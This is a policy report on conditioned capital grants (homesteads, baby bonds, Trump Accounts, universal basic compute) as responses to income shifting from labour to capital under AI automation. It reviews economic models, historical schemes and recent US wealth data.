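# Use-conditioned public capital grants as redistribution in an automated economy

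## What a use-conditioned capital grant is, and why automation raises the question

A capital grant is a one-off public transfer of an asset, or of money meant to become one. A plot of land counts, and so does a block of shares or a deposit in a child's investment account. A pension or a monthly payment does not, because those are regular income. Governments have often attached strings to such grants. A use condition is any rule that ties a grant to what the recipient does with it, and there are four main kinds:

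- An earning condition requires the recipient to work or occupy the asset before gaining full title. Under the US Homestead Act of 1862, for example, settlers had to live on a plot and farm it before the government gave them the deed.
- A spending condition limits the money to listed purposes. The usual example is the baby bond, an account that the state opens and funds for a child and releases in adulthood, with larger sums for poorer children. The young adult can put it towards education, a home or a business, but not a holiday.
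- A holding condition bars the owner from selling, pledging or withdrawing the asset for a set time, or ever. A citizen might receive shares that pay her dividends for life and that nobody may buy from her.
- A behaviour condition makes the grant depend on an act unrelated to the asset, such as finishing school or voting. The word "use" fits this one loosely, but governments attach it to the same grants for similar reasons.

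Schemes often stack these. A baby bond carries a holding condition while the child grows up and a spending condition afterwards.

The idea is much older than computers, but concern about AI has revived it. The worry is that if machines do most of the work, income will move from wages to whoever owns the machines, and most people own very little. Universal basic capital (UBC) would address this by giving every person income-earning assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Universal basic income (UBI) would pay everyone regular cash with no conditions, without changing who owns what. A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, called a sovereign wealth fund when a national or state government holds it. It can use its returns to pay every resident an equal amount, called a social dividend. Some proposals would share out compute, the processing power used to train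 and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho of the research group Epoch AI rank such proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people in all areas.) Under universal basic income (UBI), citizens influence firms only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state shareholder rights, which it keeps if a firm moves abroad. Under universal basic capital (UBC), citizens hold the shares themselves, and their dividends don't pass through the treasury.

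The two compare this to the choice between cash and food stamps. Anyone with a UBI could buy shares with it, so a government that insists on giving shares needs a reason, and they offer three. People may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated control of capital may harm everybody else. And the state may be able to invest, or to secure control, more cheaply than millions of small savers can. Use conditions rest on much the same reasons, but they are in tension with the case for UBC. UBC was supposed to give people control over capital, and an owner who may not sell has less control than an ordinary shareholder.

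### How automation moves income to owners

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets as interest, dividends, rent and profit. The labour share is the part that pays for work. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the capital share in rich countries has ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

The standard explanation for why it has stayed in that range, even though machines have multiplied for two centuries, is that capital and labour are gross complements. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. When capital grows faster than the number of workers, the return on each unit falls by more than enough to cancel the extra quantity. If the stock of capital doubles, for example, the return per unit falls by more than half, and owners as a group earn less than before. Meanwhile,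 each hour of work becomes more valuable because labour is now scarcer relative to capital. Accumulation by the rich has therefore tended to correct itself, at least in its effect on income shares.

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that capital substitutes easily for labour and always has, so accumulation by the rich raises capital's share of income and inequality reinforces itself. Trammell and Patel think this is wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not substitute easily for labour. But they think Piketty's claim will become true once robots and computers can do everything workers do. A new robot would then be useful without a worker, so its return would hold up however many robots there were, and the share of income going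 to robot owners would climb towards 100%.

Workers in an economy with far more machines could earn more than they do today while their share of total income shrinks. The argument for capital grants is mainly about that share and the influence that comes with it.

### Who owns the capital now

A rising capital share would change only the source of people's income if everyone owned the same amount of capital, but ownership in the United States is very unequal. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the series began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), which uses data from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The bottom half's share peaked at 4.1% in 1992 and fell below 1% after the housing crash. In the first quarter of 2026,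 the top 1% held $55.0 trillion, about 13 times the bottom half's $4.2 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026) and *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026).

Wealth inequality is growing even within the top 1%. The wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

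Shares matter most here, and they are more concentrated than wealth in general. Beren reports that the top 1% own about 51% of equities and mutual funds. The bottom half own 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Poorer households mostly own housing. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house plays no part in making or running computers and robots, so its owner gains little from a large advance in automation.

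These recent numbers are partly forecasts. The Federal Reserve surveys household finances in detail only every three years, and its staff project each group's balance sheet forward from the latest survey, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. A change of a tenth of a point between quarters therefore means little, though the gap between 2% and 32% is too large to dismiss.

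### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the bottom half of the population earns 20% of all wages and owns 2.5% of all capital. The wage figure is an assumption. The capital figure matches the bottom half's share of net worth in late 2025, from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). Suppose also that all capital earns the same return, and that the people with the lowest wages also have the least wealth, which is only roughly true.

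| Case | Capital share | Bottom half's income from wages | Bottom half's income from capital | Total, as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40% | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| After automation, same owners | 80% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| After automation, a fifth of all capital shared equally | 80% | 4% | 9.6% | 13.6% |

Before automation, wages make up 60% of national income, and the bottom half receives a fifth of them, or 12% of national income. Its income from capital adds another 1%. When the capital share doubles to 80%, the bottom half's wages fall to 4% of national income, while its capital income rises only to 2%. Its total share drops from 13% to 6%, even though nobody has lost assets or a share of total wages. Total output would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 for these people to have the same income as before.

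If everyone received equal title to a fifth of all capital, taken from existing owners in proportion to their holdings, the poorer half of the population would get 10% of all capital. It would also keep its 2.5% share of the remaining four fifths, which is another 2%. With capital earning 80% of national income, this combined 12% would yield 9.6% of national income, and wages would bring the total to 13.6%.

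The result depends on three assumptions. If most of the new income comes from company shares, the bottom half's 1.1% of equities is a better guide than its 2.5% of wealth, and the 6% falls to a little under 5%. If the capital share reaches 100%, a fifth of all capital is not quite enough to hold the bottom half at 13%, which would take about 22%. If recipients sold half of the grant to richer households and spent the money, they would end up with 9.6% of income instead of 13.6%, which is why the dispute over saleable holdings matters.

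### A model of when ownership decides

The example simply assumed that the capital share would double. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask under what conditions it would rise, and how far. Their framework has two ingredients. Output needs physical capital, meaning every machine that does something physical, chips and robots included. It also needs cognitive work to direct those machines, which can come from people or from AI software:

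Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output, K physical capital, H human cognitive work, and G the rule that combines human and AI thinking into one cognitive input. Capital and cognitive input are complements throughout, because neither machines nor instructions accomplish anything without the other. The three economists also assume that AI grows faster than human work. The model's results then depend on G, that is, on whether AI complements human thought or replaces it.

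If AI is a tool, people remain essential to every task, so as software becomes plentiful, human thinking becomes the bottleneck and is paid accordingly. AI software's share of income rises for a while and then falls towards zero, and output is still split between capital and labour.

With partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, while others still need a person. Workers move into the tasks that need them. Because output cannot grow without those tasks, their price rises as everything else gets cheaper, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Output rises more than it does with tool AI, and inequality may stay high for longer, but labour eventually keeps a substantial share of income in both cases.

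Full automation breaks this pattern. The paper defines transformative AI as software that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. Human thought is then no longer essential, and because software can spread to whatever hardware exists, cognitive input stops being scarce and hardware becomes the scarce input. In the long run of this model, the share of income going to physical capital, such as chips and robots, approaches 100%. The shares going to labour and AI software fall to zero, though software's share may rise sharply first.

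The same framework shows why ownership settles the matter only under full automation. Write π for the capital share. Once the software share has faded, inequality in what people bring to the economy is

π² × (inequality of capital) + (1 − π)² × (inequality of human skills) + 2π(1 − π) × (how far the two go together)

At a capital share of 40%, the three weights are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48, so the spread of skills counts for more than the spread of capital. At 80% they are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32. At 100% only the first term is left, and inequality depends entirely on how capital is distributed. Spreading capital more evenly lowers inequality in the other scenarios too, but schooling and pay still matter a good deal there.

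Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that they do not specify market structure, markups or how much households choose to save. They also give no dates or magnitudes and take no view on how much inequality is too much. They assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, which might not hold if a few AI companies had strong monopoly power. Profits might then go to the owners of the software, and people granted chips or robots would not share in them.

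The framework's measure of inequality in endowments uses logarithms, which are undefined for zero and negative numbers, so it cannot include the quarter of Americans who, by Trammell and Patel's figure, have zero or negative wealth. A second measure, based on incomes, avoids this problem. The framework also holds the inequality of capital constant over time, whereas Trammell and Patel expect it to grow because the rich save more and have access to private investments with higher returns. If they are right, the effect of a single round of grants would slowly fade.

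### Reasons to doubt full automation

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, identifies two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay: that labour's share of income goes to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. One can accept the forecast about labour and still prefer a different remedy. The forecast is also open to question, mainly because some tasks may continue to need people.

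Partial automation is one version of this. Another holds even if machines can do everything, because customers may want a human to do the work. A concert with human performers is a different product from a flawless robot concert. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that this preference can be weak and still give labour a large share of income. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of goods from machines and L the quantity of human services. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. With one unit of human services per person, the labour share is about 9% when there is one unit of machine goods, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten. The share rises because people gain less and less from additional machine goods, so they spend a larger part of their income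 on human services, which remain scarce.

Trammell nonetheless doubts that the labour share will hold up. Like human services, land, beaches and patented goods stay scarce. Armies, lawsuits and marketing can absorb any amount of capital, because success depends on having more than the other side. Human services also take up time, and people give up more by going to a concert when the alternatives at home are extremely good. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP today, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Even if the labour share did hold up, a handful of star performers might collect most of it.

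The evidence on jobs up to late 2026 is not enough to tell which scenario is coming. Writing in September, Growiec and colleagues call AI's economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, and blame slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise. They also cite a 2025 finding by Minniti and co-authors that AI development has lowered the labour share across European regions. A falling labour share in the 2020s would fit every scenario in the Growiec model, not only full automation, because AI's share of income rises at first in all of them, including those where it later fades.

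Proposals for capital grants are a kind of insurance against a future that may not arrive, and their supporters disagree about what the policy should provide. Some want to give people productive assets that they must put to work, as the homestead acts did with land. Others would give each person a financial stake with limits on selling or spending it, as baby bonds and most versions of universal basic capital (UBC) would. Still others would pay people an income, from a public wealth fund or directly from taxes, without transferring assets to them.

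## The case for giving people productive assets they must put to work

Supporters of the homestead model think that people should own what they work with, and that the state should grant productive assets on condition that recipients use them. In their view, a dividend cheque does not provide most of what makes ownership valuable. A family that has to grow a crop learns to farm and lives on what it grows, so it depends less on an employer or a welfare office.

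Running an asset may also give people political power. A common worry about basic income, as Trammell and Ho explain it, is that it relies on the state continuing to pay people whose labour has become nearly worthless. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because industry brought literate workers together in cities, where they could strike for political representation. People who controlled some of the machinery in an automated economy could still threaten to stop it. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version in which each citizen owns valuable equipment fitted with a "kill switch". They also think the worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour the market values little. That's a fair reply, but those people live among workers who pay taxes and expect pensions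 of their own, which would no longer be true under full automation.

The work requirement also has a more practical purpose, which is to keep out speculators. Someone with enough money can buy 10,000 acres, or about sixty farms, but can't live on all of them. A family that wanted to farm anyway loses little by having to live on the land and farm it. The rule therefore separates farmers from speculators without officials having to guess applicants' motives, provided that somebody checks whether they comply.

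### The terms of the Homestead Act

President Lincoln signed the Homestead Act in May 1862. It let a settler claim up to 160 acres of public land, or 80 acres where the government's price was $2.50 an acre instead of the usual $1.25. The filing fee was $10, and commissions brought the total to about $18.

Applicants had to be at least 21 or the head of a family, although military service could substitute for age. They also had to be citizens, or immigrants who had formally declared that they intended to become citizens. The Act excluded anyone who had borne arms against the United States, which in 1862 meant Confederates. Single women and widows could claim land. Most Black Americans could not until emancipation and the citizenship laws that followed. Most Native Americans, from whom the United States had taken the land, were not citizens.

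Claimants had to swear that they wanted the land to settle and farm themselves, and not for anyone else's benefit. They then had to live on it and farm it for five years. If they left for more than six months, the land went back to the government. At the end, two witnesses had to confirm that the claimant had lived on the land and farmed it, and the claimant had to swear that they had sold none of it. The government then issued a patent, which gave full title with no further conditions, so the owner could farm, mortgage or sell the land. Creditors could never seize it for debts from before the patent was issued.

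Settlers who didn't want to wait five years could buy the land at the government's price, in practice after living on it and farming it for about six months. At $1.25 an acre, 160 acres cost $200. This option helped families who needed title to borrow for equipment, but it also made speculation easier, since people could get land to resell in months instead of years. Some claimants lied about having lived on the land.

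### Lincoln's ladder from wages to ownership

Lincoln described the economy he wanted in his September 1859 *Address to the Wisconsin State Agricultural Society* (reprinted by Teaching American History). He contrasted two theories of labour. According to the "mud-sill" theory, people work only when an owner of capital hires or buys them, and a hired labourer stays one for life. The advocates of "free labor" replied that a "prudent, penniless beginner" works for wages, saves enough to buy tools or land, works for himself for a while, and eventually hires another beginner. Lincoln said that most people in the free states were neither hirers nor hired, but worked with their families on their own farms and in their own shops, "asking no favors of capital". He declined to say which theory he preferred, but the speech clearly favours free labour.

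He also thought that working one's own land well improved the mind. He said that a farmer who cultivates thoroughly takes pride in the result and gets twice as much done with less fatigue, while a careless one lets his fences fall and his cattle trespass. He argued that every worker needed an education because people should use their own minds to direct their own labour, and that no occupation combined labour with thought as agreeably as farming.

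This is an argument for ownership through work, but Lincoln's beginner buys his land with savings. The Homestead Act made the land nearly free but left settlers to find the money for a plough, animals, a house and food until the first harvest, so they usually still had to work for wages first. Automation threatens that step, because a beginner who can't find paid work has nothing to save. A modern grant would have to replace the savings as well as make the asset cheaper. Automation would also make it harder to blame people who never became owners. Lincoln's free-labour advocates attributed a lifetime of hired work to dependence, improvidence, folly or "singular misfortune", and such misfortune might be normal in an automated economy.

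### Girishankar's AI Homestead

In *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, discusses Lincoln's ladder. He worries that if mid-level office workers such as paralegals and insurance adjusters were out of work for long, their families would draw down savings, tap retirement accounts and put off buying homes, so they would stop turning wages into assets. He proposes an "AI Homestead" policy with five parts.

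| Part | What people would get | What they would have to do | Does title pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Vouchers and tax breaks for AI training | Take the training | No |
| Mobility | Professional credentials that are valid across state lines, and insurance against losing a job to automation | Hold a credential, or lose a job to automation | No |
| Business formation | Tax relief on shares in small businesses that use AI productively, and a stake for workers in federally supported AI ventures | Start, invest in or work for such a business | Yes, to shares |
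| Data | Legal rights to some of the value of the data they generate | Generate data, which they do already | To data, but not to machines |
| Compute commons | Computing power from a local pool at below-market rates | Be a local entrepreneur, school or community college | No |

The compute commons is the most distinctive part. Five "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest networks of data centres, control about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Girishankar would make major federal permits and support conditional on these companies contributing part of their capacity to pools for the communities that host their data centres. He compares this to the railroads, which received land grants and carried mail at regulated rates, and to natural gas pipelines, which must give other companies access. He also thinks communities have the leverage to get this capacity, since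 $98 billion of data-centre projects were blocked or delayed in one quarter of 2025. He doesn't specify how much capacity the companies would have to contribute, what the rates would be or who would run the pools.

Girishankar writes that host communities should gain "an ownership stake" in this infrastructure, but they would get cheaper access while the companies kept ownership of the data centres. Only the workers' shares would give people ownership of productive capital, and only employees of participating firms would receive them. None of the five parts includes the Homestead Act's central feature, a period of work that turns a provisional claim into full ownership.

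### Blasi's homestead stakes

Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, wants as many citizens as possible to have "homestead stakes" in AI. In an interview with ImpactAlpha, *Give workers a stake in AI's upside*, he proposes a national AI fund alongside state funds, modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend. The funds would buy shares in a diversified basket of AI companies, partly with borrowed money. Blasi points out that rich people build wealth by borrowing a dollar, investing it in a business that earns more than the loan costs, repaying the loan and keeping the asset. The method works only if returns exceed interest, and the funds would still owe the money if AI shares crashed.

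Blasi lists several other sources for the state funds:

- money from state treasuries;
- tax-free bonds;
- a tax on the AI industry's use of electricity, the internet and real estate;
- gifts from billionaires;
- interest-free federal loans;
- stock options worth 1% of each AI company's equity every year, which the state would ask the companies to issue.

Payments would go first to retirees whose jobs AI had affected, then to affected workers close to retirement, and then into baby bonds for young children. Initially, the top 10% of earners in each state would get nothing. Recipients would have to do weekly service work for non-profits.

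Blasi calls this a "technology homestead program" and says it is not a payments programme. But the funds would hold the shares, and recipients, except for the children with baby bonds, would get payments without owning the shares. The work requirement also differs from the one in the 1862 Act. Farming a claim made the land productive and taught the settler to farm it, whereas helping at a food bank does not make a portfolio of AI shares more productive. In this report's terms, the requirement is a behaviour condition, not an earning condition.

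Another of Blasi's proposals comes closer to the original, because people would become owners through work connected to the asset. He would require the dominant AI companies to share equity with all their employees as a condition of using energy and internet infrastructure, and he thinks they could easily extend the plans to contractors and vendors. But the proposal would miss everyone whom automation had already put out of work.

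### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first favoured a more conventional scheme. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed taxing companies and land and distributing some of the wealth. In a 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), he predicted that compute would become "the currency of the future".

In May 2024, Altman wondered on the All-In podcast whether universal basic compute might suit the future better than universal basic income. Everybody would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he said people would get "not dollars" but part of the productivity. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

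Altman has since returned to the idea without settling on it. In *Three Observations* (2025), he is open to "strange-sounding ideas" such as a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but adds that driving down the cost of AI might achieve the same thing. In July 2025 he suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, who could use, sell or pool their shares, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. His example, quoted in Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, was a trillion tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. A trillion a year is about 32,000 every second, so most people would presumably sell their tokens, pool them or hand them to AI agents.

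Altman hopes that people will use their slice to make things, but they would have no obligation to, and could sell it at once. They would get a saleable right to use chips and data centres, not ownership of them. The value of that right depends on how the scheme defines it. According to *Three Observations*, the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed number of tokens from today's models would lose 90% of its resale value in twelve months, so holding them would be very unlike owning a field. A fixed share of the world's capacity would hold its value better, because it would yield more tokens as they got cheaper. Berggruen and Gardels write in *Universal Basic Capital* that it remains to be seen how anyone would apportion the compute in practice.

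OpenAI's 2026 policy paper proposes "startup-in-a-box" packages of micro-grants, model contracts and shared infrastructure for people who want to start a business, The Decoder reports. This less famous OpenAI idea is closer to homesteading, because recipients would at least have declared what they meant to do with the grant.

### The objection from scale

A farm of 160 acres suited this model because a family could work it, and a much bigger farm had no great advantage. Lincoln told a Wisconsin audience that he had scarcely ever known a "mammoth" farm to sustain itself. He said he had more than once seen a man lose a fortune on one, and then somebody "of modest aims" make a good living on a fraction of the ground.

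AI capital is different, because large data centres use it much more efficiently than households can. Holwerda (2026), in *Sam Altman wants to take your RAM*, quotes Altman himself as calling it "quite terrible" for everyone to keep scarce memory chips at home, "being used 5% of the time". Altman has a stake in this argument, since OpenAI needs those chips for its own data centres, but the arithmetic is sound. If household machines sat idle 95% of the time, it could take up to twenty of them to do the work of one that ran constantly. Trammell and Ho point out that scale can matter for financial ownership too, for instance if only large investors can buy into private firms.

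One reply is that people can use a data centre without owning it. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), Altman recalls how cloud computing freed small startups from running their own racks of servers. He expects a bigger change when a startup can consist of two or three people and "a ton of GPUs", the chips that run AI. He told Axios, in *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), that people with ideas and no technical skill can now build things themselves. Girishankar's compute pools also separate owning the infrastructure from using it.

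Blasi replies that a small share of a large company can be worth a lot. He says an employee plan holding 3% of ExxonMobil could give the average employee several hundred thousand dollars. The figure is plausible, since 3% of a $500 billion company with 60,000 employees would be $250,000 per employee.

Both replies are reasonable, but each gives up part of what made homesteading attractive. Access to compute lets people build skills and businesses, but the data centre's owner can raise the price or cut them off, so people gain little independence and no kill switch. Shares give people property that nobody can cut them off from, but shareholders don't have to learn or do anything, and an individual's holding is too small to influence the company.

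The access reply also assumes that people will have something to contribute. Altman expects "agency, willfulness, and determination" to be extremely valuable, and that may well be right while AI still needs human direction. Under full automation, as Growiec and colleagues define it, software would direct machines better than people could. The most productive use of a share of compute would then be to rent it to whoever had the best software, and requiring owners to run it themselves would waste it. People would still have a reason to want their own capital, but making them work it would no longer help them or anyone else.

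## The case for giving each person a restricted financial stake

Someone with nothing to contribute to a data centre can still own part of the company that runs it. Supporters of financial stakes want to give each person money or shares, at birth or in early adulthood, and leave the management to others, so the recipient needs no equipment or special skill. Because a stake is easy to sell and spend, most of these schemes restrict it. Their designers disagree about how strict the limits should be, largely because they have different reasons for giving people a stake.

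### Paine's compensation for lost land

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, argued that society owed a debt to people without land. The earth in its natural state, he held, belonged to everyone. Farmers made it far more productive and deserved to own what they had added, but nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, so they came to own both. Everyone else lost their share of the common property without compensation. Each landowner therefore owed the community a ground-rent.

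Paine proposed collecting this rent by taxing estates when their owners died. The money would fund payments of £15 to everyone at 21 and £10 a year to everyone from the age of 50. Rich people would be paid too, because the money was compensation for a natural share that they had also lost. Paine set no conditions on the £15, but he suggested that a young couple could use their combined £30 to buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres.

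The lack of conditions follows from Paine's argument that the grant is compensation. A driver who pays for damage to someone's car doesn't get to decide whether the owner repairs it. But Paine also hoped that people who started out with something would be less likely to become a burden on society. That reason leaves more room for conditions, since it depends on people using the money well.

### Ackerman and Alstott's freedom to fail

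Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, two Yale law professors, revived the idea in *The Stakeholder Society* (1999). They proposed giving every American citizen $80,000, then roughly the price of four years at a private college and more than $150,000 in today's money. Most people would get it in four yearly instalments in their early twenties, and students could draw on it sooner. An annual 2% tax on wealth above an exemption would initially pay for the grants. Recipients who could afford it would repay the money, with interest, when they died.

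Ackerman and Alstott would let recipients spend the money on anything, because they think the state should give citizens a fair start and then stay neutral between their plans. A list of approved purposes would favour a person who wants a degree over one who wants to spend two years writing songs. They also think that people can take responsibility only for choices they were free to make. They accept that some recipients will waste the money.

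Even they would not give everyone control of the principal. People who had not finished high school would get only the interest on their stake. This is a behaviour condition, and it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the argument, because a school dropout may have good plans.

The British economist Julian Le Grand and David Nissan proposed a middle way in *A Capital Idea* (2000), a pamphlet that helped lead to Britain's Child Trust Fund. Every 18-year-old would get £10,000, funded by inheritance tax, in an account whose trustees would have to approve a plan for spending it. Trustees could accept good plans that a fixed list of permitted uses would exclude, but someone would have to read several hundred thousand plans a year.

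### Hamilton and Darity's baby bonds

In *Can "Baby Bonds" Eliminate the Racial Wealth Gap in Putative Post-Racial America?* (2010), the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity argue that inheritances and gifts from parents explain more of the wealth gap between Black and white Americans than income or saving habits do, so urging Black families to save more would not close it. They propose that the government open trust accounts for newborns and base the deposit on their families' wealth, with $50,000 or $60,000 for children in the poorest quarter. The children could use the money from age 18. The rules would not mention race, but Black children would get larger deposits on average because their families own much less.

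Baby bonds are meant to close a gap in wealth. This gives their designers a reason, which Ackerman and Alstott lack, to restrict how the money is spent. A grant spent on a holiday does not serve that purpose, so the designers limit withdrawals to uses that tend to build wealth.

Such lists can exclude some of the best ways to build wealth. Paying off a credit card that charges 25% interest would add more to a young adult's wealth than almost any investment, yet debt repayment is rarely on the list. The restrictions also limit only people who depend on the public grant, while someone with richer parents can spend a family gift on a car.

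### Connecticut's rules

In 2021, Connecticut became the first US state to enact baby bonds. The state automatically enrols every baby born since 1 July 2023 whose birth was covered by HUSKY, its Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. It invests $3,200 for each child in a trust that the treasurer manages.

The child can claim the money between the ages of 18 and 30, after meeting a financial education requirement, and must live in Connecticut at the time. Money that nobody claims goes back to the trust. There are four permitted uses:

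- education or job training in Connecticut;
- a home in Connecticut;
- a business in Connecticut;
- retirement savings.

State officials project that a claim will be worth about $11,000 at 18 and up to $24,000 at 30. This implies growth of about 7% a year before inflation, so these sums will buy less than they would today. The oldest children turn 18 in July 2041, so nobody has spent any of the money yet. The residence rules serve the state as much as the child, since someone who moves to Boston for a job at 22 gets nothing unless they move back before the deadline.

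### The rules of Trump Accounts

The federal government's version is much larger in reach and smaller per child. Congress created Trump Accounts in the tax and spending law of July 2025, and they opened on 4 July 2026. At the launch, the U.S. Treasury presented them as a remedy for uneven share ownership, which would give children a stake in the economy "from day one". Axios' *Trump Accounts for kids* and InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) set out the main rules:

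- Children under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account, but only US citizens born from 2025 to 2028 can get the government's $1,000.
- Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year. Gifts from governments and charities don't count towards this limit.
- The money normally goes into index funds of mostly American companies.
- Nobody can withdraw it before the year in which the child turns 18, except in rare cases such as the child's death.

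From then on, the account follows the rules for a traditional individual retirement account (IRA), and the owner can leave the money invested or withdraw it. Families get no tax deduction for their contributions, so that money isn't taxed again, but the $1,000 and the investment growth are taxed as ordinary income on withdrawal. Withdrawals before age 59½ also incur a 10% tax, with exceptions that include higher education and a first home, as Parker Tax Publishing explains.

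Connecticut pays only for uses on its list. The federal scheme lets an 18-year-old buy a motorcycle but charges a 10% penalty. The exceptions to the penalty don't cover starting a business, although the Treasury named "entrepreneurship" among the purposes of the accounts.

### Who has claimed the money

Trump Accounts began as an opt-in scheme. Before the government switched to automatic enrolment, it had processed about 5.6 million sign-up forms, while 73.4 million children were eligible, according to Tronco (2026) in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*. On 1 October the Treasury automatically opened accounts for the roughly 60 million children who didn't have one. Greene (2026) reports in *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* that parents had already opened accounts for about 10 million others.

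Even when an account is created automatically, a parent has to claim it and separately request the $1,000. Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the new accounts in the first week, according to Paudel's *60 million children got Trump Accounts* (2026). By early December, about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000. That is roughly a quarter of those eligible, by a Wall Street Journal estimate quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026).

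The December percentage is lower than the one InvestmentNews reported in June, when 1.4 million sign-ups covered 39% of eligible children, but the two have different bases. The June figure implies about 3.6 million eligible children, which is one year's births, and the December figure implies nearly two years' worth. The number of children with a claim on the money has risen, but more slowly than the number eligible.

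On 1 December, more than 27 million accounts held over $9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). Most of this seems to come from one gift. Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 each for up to 25 million children. The children must be aged ten or under, born too early for the federal deposit, and living in ZIP codes where the median income is below $150,000, which covers most of the country. *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (Primack, 2026) reports that Dell said in late November that over 90% of the gift was still unclaimed. The Dells' pledge, $1.7 billion in federal deposits, and just over $1 billion from family and friends would together make up almost the whole total. If the total does include the pledge, more than half of the money is in accounts that no parent has claimed.

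Richer families were quicker to sign up. In June, 14% of accounts belonged to families earning at least $200,000, although only about 5% of households with children earn that much. Their share of accounts was thus nearly three times their share of households, which InvestmentNews calls "at least a slight overrepresentation". Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had predicted that requiring families to opt in would produce "a system used primarily by those best equipped to navigate it".

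Primack says most parents haven't claimed the $1,000 because they don't know about the accounts, dislike the president's name on them, or give up on an app that requires many clicks and sensitive documents. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in a September survey that EconoTimes cites, 65% of parents whose children qualified had heard of the accounts, far more than have claimed the money. More parents may claim it in the spring, when most tax-filing services will offer the option.

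### Shares from company founders

Nearly a million parents claimed accounts around Thanksgiving, largely because of a new gift. On 25 November, SpaceX (2026) promised one newly issued share to every "currently active" account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match it. The two shares were worth about $255 at that day's price. Musk has also said he will give every child another share each year, but has not explained how. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, has pledged more than 2 million shares for children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas, with an emphasis on those near her home in central Texas, according to *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* (Lake, 2026).

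News reports valued the doubled Musk pledge at about $18 billion, assuming some 70 million children would benefit. But Lin (2026) points out in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* that the company hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts count as active. If the gift reached only the 10 million accounts that parents had opened by October, it would be worth about $2.5 billion.

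The price can also change a lot before the shares arrive. SpaceX is due to transfer its half in December and Musk his in June 2027. The stock fell about 13% between Musk's first promise in October and his second in November (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). Families also generally can't sell donated shares for up to five years. An index fund would have spread the risk of a price drop over hundreds of companies.

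The gift does almost nothing to spread control of companies. Lin calculates that 70 million new shares would reduce existing owners' stakes by about 0.5% but their voting power by only 0.1%, because some existing shares carry ten votes each. Musk would keep about 82% of the votes. Children would own shares directly, as universal basic capital (UBC) requires, but would have almost no influence over the company.

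### What small deposits grow into

If a $1,000 deposit earns 5% a year after inflation, with no tax or fees, it grows to $2,407 in today's money after 18 years (1,000 × 1.05^18). At the same return, children who start with more, or whose families can add to the account, can end up with a much larger balance.

| Deposit | Value at 18, in today's money |
|---|---|
| $1,000 at birth (Trump Account, nothing added) | $2,407 |
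| $3,200 at birth (Connecticut) | $7,701 |
| $60,000 at birth (Hamilton and Darity's largest) | $144,397 |
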